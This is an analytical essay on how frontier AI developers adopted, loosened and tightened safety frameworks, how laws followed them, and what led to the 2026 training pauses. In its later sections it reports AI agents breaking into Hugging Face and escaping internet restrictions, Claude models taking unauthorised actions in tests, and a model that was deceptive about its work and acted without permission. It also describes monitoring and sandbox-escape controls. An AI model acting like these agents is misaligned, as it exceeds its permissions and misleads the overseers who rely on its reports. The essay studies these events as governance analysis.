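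If recruits do reward companies for safety, they can reward only the practices they see. A promise to test models for help with biological weapons is easier to mention in a job interview than an internal audit department. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. This is consistent with companies competing on visible practices, although they may also have neglected audits because nobody had asked for them.

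Amodei's account also combines persuasion with material pressure. Job candidates care about a practice because someone, perhaps a teacher or a poster on an online forum, convinced them of its value. A rival company may adopt the practice only because it is losing good researchers, and that pressure would disappear if recruits began to care more about pay or computing power.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

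METR hoped from the start that voluntary policies would serve as practice for regulation, and Amodei called them a prototype for it. Legislators largely used them that way. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. California enacted its successor, SB 53, a year later. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 is much narrower and relies on transparency.

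SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The table compares the law with similar rules elsewhere, based mostly on CSIS's descriptions.

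| Rule | Status | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional, with the same duty to disclose |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by mid-2026 | Required |
| EU code of practice | A way for signatories to show that they comply with the EU AI Act | Not required by the Act itself |

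All four rules call for developers to assess and reduce risks and to publish a framework, though companies may redact it. The EU code also adopts what is recognisably METR's idea, requiring companies to define risk levels by what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached.

Companies wrote the first policies before these laws existed, so legal duty cannot explain them. If anything, the policies influenced the laws. CSIS found that the strictest American bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators while they were debating the state bills. Companies had an interest in laws that required what they already did. But without the earlier policies, legislators might have had no tested model to copy, and could have passed a stricter law or none at all.

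Laws that developers expected probably influenced the later versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), five leading developers issued new versions of their policies in 2025: OpenAI in April, Anthropic in May, Meta in July, xAI in August and Google DeepMind in September. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that the same five published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. New models also appeared throughout these months, so the timing alone doesn't show that the laws caused the changes.

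METR's count of twelve developers seems to be the latest public total. The five developers in the 2026 index were already among them, so the growth since then may have been mainly in the number and length of documents. Anthropic now has a compliance document for California alongside its voluntary policy. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework. If other companies follow, they could keep a legally required document while changing their voluntary promises more freely.

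The law may also keep these policies in place without making them more effective. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", when catastrophic risk calls for proven capabilities and verified compliance. Fining developers that break their own frameworks partly addresses this problem, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to write vague ones.

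### Did adoption change conduct?

The policies' contents give some reason for doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

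A company that combined the best practice from each policy would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies had therefore not copied many practices that a rival had already shown to be possible. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Most policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so it would be hard to prove that a company had violated its policy.

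These scores measure what companies promise, so a careless company with a well-written policy could outscore a careful one with a brief policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to assess what five leading developers had put into practice. It rated two frameworks as substantially implemented, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers and could not determine how fully two others had been implemented.

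The best evidence on conduct concerns the White House commitments. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, including to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on capabilities and limitations. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

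The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one fits the individual scores it reports. Some high scores mean little, since companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking because the promise didn't apply to them.

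The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. This resembles the sociologists' finding that late adopters more often adopt a policy without carrying it out. But several of the later signatories mostly used other companies' models, so some of the promises were a poor fit for them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on safety frameworks, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for other companies. The forum may have spread good practice, or the largest developers may have had more staff to do the work and publish it. One of the 30 indicators also depended largely on forum membership.

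These scores don't measure the pledge's effect. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. A company might protect its model weights well and not disclose it for security reasons. The researchers also searched for actions from the beginning of 2023, before any company had signed, so companies could earn points for things they were already doing. To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need to score the same companies before July 2023 and compare them with similar companies that never signed.

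Some testimony suggests that these policies changed what companies did. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic's security, red-teaming and other safety teams had greatly increased hiring to meet the company's own policy in time. He also advised other companies to write their policies into product and research plans, so that missing a safety deadline would delay a launch. This could solve the problem that Ali and colleagues found in ordinary technology firms, where safety staff had good arguments but no control over launch dates, though no outsider has shown how often it has worked.

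Holden Karnofsky thinks critics expect too much polish from these early policies. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He argued that rigorous risk management could take decades because nobody can yet study the dangerous systems, and that companies should start with something rough. Google DeepMind had called its framework "exploratory" and said it expected to change it significantly. Karnofsky was not neutral, since METR had thanked him for help with the framing and language of its original proposal.

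His defence explains the low scores quite well, but it depends on the later drafts being better. He suggested judging companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they eventually resolve the questions those policies leave open. The leading companies do revise often, but not necessarily for the better, since Zhu found that three-quarters of the substantive changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

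## Do stronger models and closer rivals tighten safety practice or loosen it?

In May 2025 Anthropic added strict new safeguards to a model without knowing whether it needed them. Nine months later the company withdrew its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Its models were improving quickly and its rivals were competing hard throughout, so neither pressure alone explains why it became more cautious in one case and less in the other. OpenAI's record is just as mixed. To explain the difference, we need to know what each company had measured, what it had already promised and what it would have had to give up to be more cautious.

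### Safeguards for a model that might not have needed them

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI safety levels, or ASLs. Until 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against skilled attackers who don't work for a state.

The relevant threshold for the new model, Claude Opus 4, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined it in version 2.2 of its policy as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use such weapons. Its evaluators compared what an attacker with money and up to a year could do using the model with what the same attacker could do using the online resources of 2023.

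Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model crossed this threshold. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same time, so it was not applying the stricter standard to every new model.

Uncertainty was enough because version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, the burden of proof fell on worried engineers, who had to show that the launch was unsafe.

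Under ASL-3, classifiers (AI models trained to recognise dangerous material) monitor users' requests and Opus 4's answers, and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers. The weights are a very large file, so stealing them at that speed would take long enough to give security staff a chance to notice.

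Anthropic gave up some computing power to run the classifiers and warned that they might occasionally block legitimate questions. It had also expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It still went ahead with the launch, and later described the burden as reasonable.

Anthropic also loosened the standard shortly before applying it. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that run the weights. It argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from many users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the timing gives outsiders cause for suspicion.

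The model's capability probably affected Anthropic's safeguards through the company's safety policy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began preparing the safeguards when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet require them. A company only reacting to an alarming test would have started later. Anthropic also says it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy, whose basic design came from METR. But Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Most leading developers had a safety policy by then, so it is hard to find a company with a comparable model and no policy to show the effect of capability alone.

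### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical. OpenAI rates a model High or Critical if it reaches certain levels in any of them. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as having High capability in biology. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, by treating it as having High capability in cyber operations. OpenAI released both, so it gave up much less than if it had withheld them.

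OpenAI made bigger sacrifices with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model was Critical in cyber operations, and it halted internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. In September, it designated Astra its first Critical model and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities.

The August halt fits the framework well, because a company worried only about its customers would have had little reason to restrict its own staff. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so its managers had reason to distrust internal use regardless of the framework. We can't tell from the dates which reason was necessary.

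### A restriction without a threshold

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because the model could help attackers break into computer systems, but this decision owed less to a written threshold. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had only promised to keep assessing cyber operations and to consider phased releases for models that were good at them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber operations, and Anthropic's list of changes up to July doesn't include one.

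Here the capability seems to have mattered more than any rule, although Anthropic's response had precedents. Developers had known about staged release since GPT-2 and restricted access since GPT-3.

Mythos Preview also seems to have changed minds outside the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, but that Mythos Preview made the risks undeniable. He says Anthropic's peers have been coming round to positions the company had advocated for years. Amodei himself had favoured laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, but now wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

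Amodei has an interest in presenting his company's model as historic and its earlier advice as correct. But his account fits what Anthropic wrote in February, before Mythos Preview, when it complained that federal action on safety was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable". Years of steady progress in capabilities had apparently done less to prompt action on safety than one conspicuous jump. The positions that others adopted after the jump had existed before it, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

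### What the companies removed from their policies

The table compares the main passages before and after the revisions of 2025 and 2026.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: when it must pause or delay | It would pause training a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place (version 2.2) | It commits to delay a highly capable model only if it clearly leads, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards (version 3.0) |
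| Anthropic: safeguards at higher capabilities | A required standard for each threshold | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that it won't follow alone |
| Anthropic: reporting | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI: high-risk models | It would release only models rated medium or below after safeguards (December 2023) | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |

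Anthropic's promise to pause dated from the first version of the policy. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the pause as a commitment in that version.

But even in version 2.2, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate. METR had suggested a similar exception in 2023, so the idea came partly from the experts who had designed the policies.

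Version 3.0 made this exception the default and moved the burden of proof to those who want to delay. Anthropic now has to delay only when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that all the relevant ones are careful. It does not promise to delay in the situation it is most likely to face, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

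Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests had become ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without help from other companies and governments. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

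Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now concedes that this mostly didn't happen. The admission is informative about persuasion because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own plan's failure. Its experts had access to the models and a prepared argument, but no result that outsiders would find conclusive.

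The claim that some requirements were impossible is weaker. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that its highest level of security for model weights, SL5, was "currently not possible". But in version 3.0 Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, one level lower, even for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. SL4 may still be too hard for one company, but the RAND quotation is only about SL5.

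The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. Version 3.0, published two weeks later, drops that threshold and keeps only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. It also adds a threshold for sabotage, which covers much of the danger that had concerned Anthropic at the lower level. Anthropic may have dropped the lower threshold because it no longer measured anything useful, or because its models were about to cross it.

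A much smaller revision in 2024 raises the same doubt. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. This fits the pattern Barkett and colleagues describe, in which a company misses a standard and then relaxes it, but Anthropic's explanation is also plausible.

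Many critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some thought that laboratories' safety commitments were now worthless, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Critics also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. McKeown's theory of norm regress predicts this danger, because rivals can cite a respected company's retreat to justify their own.

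In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change and explained it at length, which is more than companies did for most of the weakened commitments that Zhu traced. The length of the explanation also suggests that Anthropic recognised a norm and felt it owed others an excuse. The reports and published safety goals in version 3.0 give outsiders more information about risks than they had before, but that information is a poor substitute for a promise to stop.

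Readers' comments changed the text slightly. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it to. The revised policy says it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic said the April clarification didn't change the policy's substance, and it is right, since any company is free to pause. Anthropic delayed a model in November without having restored the old promise.

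### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI attached conditions to the clause it added in April 2025. Before adjusting its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably more than the rival's.

These conditions should prevent a sudden collapse in safeguards, but they let the least careful developer influence everyone else. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could move down to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to show that the move added little risk, which is easier once the rival's model is available.

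Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary. OpenAI had been unusual in tracking how persuasive its models were, so it was dropping a requirement that most of its competitors didn't have.

By contrast, OpenAI had earlier promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, because the charter's concerns a careful rival and the other concerns a careless one. Anthropic draws the same distinction in version 3.0. Both companies therefore make their restraint depend on how careful their rivals are.

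Practice can also loosen without any revision. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety document, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Neither suffered much, which Panke and Petersohn would expect to encourage further breaches.

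### The race to the bottom

The usual explanation for such loosening is a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut precautions because each fears losing to the others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this race as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect.

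A game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two developers each decide whether to spend two months testing a model before release. The table gives one developer's gains, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 6 | 1 |
| Developer skips the tests | 8 | 3 |

Each developer gains 2 more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had tested.

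These figures leave out accidents. Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that skipping the tests will cause an accident, and h the loss the developer itself would suffer from one. It will test if p × h is greater than 2. If h is 10, it tests only when it thinks p is above 20 per cent. If the law made it pay for more of the damage, so that h rose to 40, it would test whenever it thought p was above 5 per cent. Harm to the public that the developer doesn't have to pay for doesn't affect this calculation.

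A long lead has a similar effect. A developer that is six months ahead can spend two months on tests and still release first, so it might gain only 0.5 instead of 2 by skipping them. If h is 10, it would then test at any probability above 5 per cent.

Stronger models can therefore push a developer toward safety testing or away from it. They raise p and perhaps h, which favours testing, but they also raise the value of being first. A rival's progress mostly shortens the developer's lead, which favours skipping the tests. It can also reduce the developer's sense of responsibility, as in Anthropic's footnote, because adding a dangerous model seems to matter less when one already exists.

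The developers could escape the game by agreeing to test. Felstead lists several forms of cooperation, including joint testing, sharing incident reports and agreeing in advance to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025. But competition law may treat an agreement to pause as a restriction on output that harms customers. Felstead argues that fear of legal action may deter companies even if it is unfounded, and proposes official guidance and legal protection for cooperation on safety. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024.

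The race to the bottom explains why developers retreated from burdensome promises better than it explains the safeguards they added in 2025. Several competitors added protections against biological misuse that year, during an intense commercial race. The best explanation seems to be that these protections delayed their releases very little. Competition is likely to make developers cut the most burdensome precautions first.

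### Governments lose interest in safety

Governments can change developers' incentives by requiring all of them to test, but in 2025 many governments became less interested in doing so. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" doesn't appear in that year's statement on AI by the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. In 2023, the G7 had asked developers in a code of conduct to test for biological threats and self-replicating models.

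The change went well beyond the G7. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability.

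Kraus attributes much of this to the Trump administration, which associated AI safety with left-wing policy and foreign interference. But he shows that the change began earlier in France. France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. The French company Mistral then raised €105 million, and in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy to oppose such rules. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former minister for digital affairs, warned that expensive rules could kill the company.

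The release of ChatGPT therefore pushed governments and companies both toward stricter safety practice and away from it. It alarmed people enough to produce the G7 code and the open letter calling for a pause. It also made companies afraid of missing out. Google's management declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and Elon Musk began planning his own AI company. France gained a national champion to protect. As these investments grew, more people stood to lose from strict rules.

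How people respond to a stronger model also seems to depend on who built it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. People mainly saw R1 as a sign that the United States might lose its lead. Both R1 and Mythos Preview showed that AI was advancing quickly, but Amodei treated Mythos Preview, his own company's model, as a reason for stricter rules.

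Governments' retreat in 2025 was only partial. Kraus notes that American states continued to pass AI laws and that several government institutes were still testing models together. But the retreat affected at least one company's policy. Anthropic had expected governments to help with the safeguards it couldn't manage alone, and it cited their inaction when it dropped its promise to pause. Weaker government pressure thus loosened a voluntary commitment, which suggests that the commitment had partly depended on the expectation of law.

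### When pressure tightens practice

Safety practices survived best when a company could follow them alone without falling behind. ASL-3 and the High designations required extra filters and security but still allowed a launch. Keeping the promise to pause, however, could have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier. Anthropic's new policy explicitly ends one of its two commitments to delay as soon as the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Companies keep their best models private for months, so outsiders can seldom measure a lead and can't easily check whether the commitment applies.

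Ambiguous test results led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it cited ambiguous results as a reason to weaken its promises. In 2025, its rule required it to assume the worst, and it could act alone. In 2026, it needed to convince governments and competitors, which had no such rule and could wait for better evidence. The danger from Mythos Preview was much easier to demonstrate, because people can check a security flaw that a model finds, but nobody can safely test whether a novice could build a biological weapon.

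Which commitments developers keep probably also depends on who would suffer and whom they would blame. If a terrorist used Claude to make a weapon, the public would bear most of the harm, but investigators might trace the weapon to Anthropic. Cyberattacks threaten banks and other businesses that buy AI, so a developer could lose customers as well as its reputation. The harm from racing would be spread across the world and hard to attribute to one company. No developer has given this as its reason for protecting some commitments and dropping others, so the evidence is only circumstantial.

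Existing rules influenced what companies did when a model looked dangerous. They gave Anthropic a reason to build safeguards early, and may explain why OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on Astra. But Anthropic's promise to pause was also an existing rule, and the company removed it before it became hard to keep. Companies that write their own rules can change the ones that would be hard to follow.

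A threshold isn't always necessary either, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though it had no threshold for cyber operations. Nearly all these examples of tightening come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have employed many people worried about AI risk. A company with few such employees might have treated the same cyber capabilities mainly as a product to sell.

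## What brought about the pauses and pacing pledges of 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic delayed its next one. Campaigners had asked for a pause in 2023, but most of the industry had carried on. At least five things could explain why 2026 was different: the Hugging Face break-in, AI systems that speed up AI research, advocacy by staff and outsiders, fear of legislation, and commercial interests around Anthropic's stock-market listing. Process tracing works better here than in most cases because the decisions have dates and the executives gave reasons for them. But the companies made several decisions, and an explanation that fits one may not fit another.

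### The order of events

Some of the caution came before the break-in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with a report from the day before, in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone.

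OpenAI disclosed the break-in in the second half of July, and the staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed about a week later. By the end of 28 July, it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

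In August OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic paused some training too, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that pretraining researchers worked on safeguards instead and product teams stopped developing new features. Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work.

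Early in September, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his call within hours. Later that month an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

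METR's evaluators started work inside Anthropic in October, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks and the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

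### What the break-in can explain

The break-in best explains what OpenAI did in the weeks after it. In a podcast on 28 July, Altman said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adjust. He also called the break-in the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, and was a little surprised that many others had reacted differently, according to InfoCity's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний просят власти США замедлить развитие отрасли* (2026). Because he named the break-in while announcing a change of view, his remarks are close to conclusive evidence that it prompted the change.

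But Altman had an obvious reason to sound shaken, because his own company's agents had attacked someone else's systems. OpenAI's position also changed less than his tone. In its statement on the staff letter, the company said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, much as it had argued in June. Altman did not sign the letter.

The controls OpenAI built afterwards are better evidence. Fortune describes monitoring tools that alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. These measures fix a particular fault, as we would expect from a response to a shock, whereas people who had long argued for slower progress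 would have asked for something broader.

OpenAI's controls did not prevent the September escape, and this time the company stopped training its most capable models. Both of its pauses therefore followed escapes by its own agents, which is harder to attribute to coincidence than a single pause would be. Around the time of the second pause, OpenAI also published guidelines for training. As thezvi summarises them, OpenAI aims to prepare something like a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, and to get approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This order of events fits Legro's theory quite well. OpenAI first repaired its precautions and resumed training, and it reconsidered how it approved training only after the precautions had failed again. A replacement was also available, because other safety-critical industries already used safety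 cases.

The break-in matters less in explaining OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also said that the training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it hoped to train future models from the same base. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might drop a product that misleads its customers. Still, the break-in gave OpenAI more reason to worry about a model that exceeds its instructions, and we can't tell whether it would have released the same model a year earlier.

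The July break-in cannot have caused Anthropic's staff transfers in April or its June statement about slowing down. But it could explain why Amodei went from wanting the world to have the option of slowing down to saying that companies must slow down. In September he gave the break-in as one of his two reasons, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

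Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the November delay. That may be true, but his word isn't strong evidence, because a newly listed company would rather present a delay as a precaution than as a response to a problem. Even if he is right, the break-in could have contributed indirectly to the decision by convincing him in July that the industry was moving too fast.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

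Amodei's other reason in September was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The 14-day rule is the best evidence that this concern influenced what Anthropic did, because the rule is meant to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and would have done nothing to stop agents from breaking into another company. Researchers may still use the new model for safety and security work in the meantime.

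Outsiders have partly confirmed the acceleration. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to AI itself, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Readers can't check most of the basis for these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

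The staff letter also concerned automated research. Its text does not mention the break-in, although several news reports connected the two. One signatory, Matthew Rahtz of Google, commented that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. In his case, advances in AI capabilities seem to have helped lead to advocacy, so the capability-shock and advocacy explanations describe successive steps in the same process.

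Faster research can't be the whole explanation, because companies that experienced it responded differently. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That article is a partisan attack on Amodei's plan, so its details need some caution. If they are right, Google saw signs similar to those Amodei saw and kept releasing models.

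The explanation is also hard to refute, because AI's contribution to research has grown gradually and almost any decision in 2026 came after some recent increase. The break-in is easier to test because it has a date, and a decision made before then counts against the break-in as a cause. To test the research explanation, researchers would need to find out which measurements executives saw and when. It would be much stronger if Anthropic's managers chose the new start date for pretraining soon after seeing an unexpected jump in research speed.

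### Staff and outside advocates

The staff letter is weaker evidence of pressure from below than its 1,134 first-day signatures suggest. Amodei signed it, along with his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow down, so its leaders didn't need the letter to convince them of that.

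The letter may have convinced each company that others agreed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, a public list of signatories shows hesitant executives how many others share their view. Amodei published his essay six weeks later and, as he could have expected by then, received a friendlier response than the 2023 campaigners had.

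The letter's wording also made it easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that the letter separates preparing to slow down from slowing down now, and "pacing" from a pause or a shutdown. People could therefore sign it without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found wide disagreement in signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped the tools of governance wouldn't become excessive.

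Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a larger, premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He describes a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocacy organisations. Advocates do coordinate, and a campaign this large would need money and planning. But evidence of planning doesn't establish that the campaign changed a company's decision, and the government had not mandated a slowdown by December.

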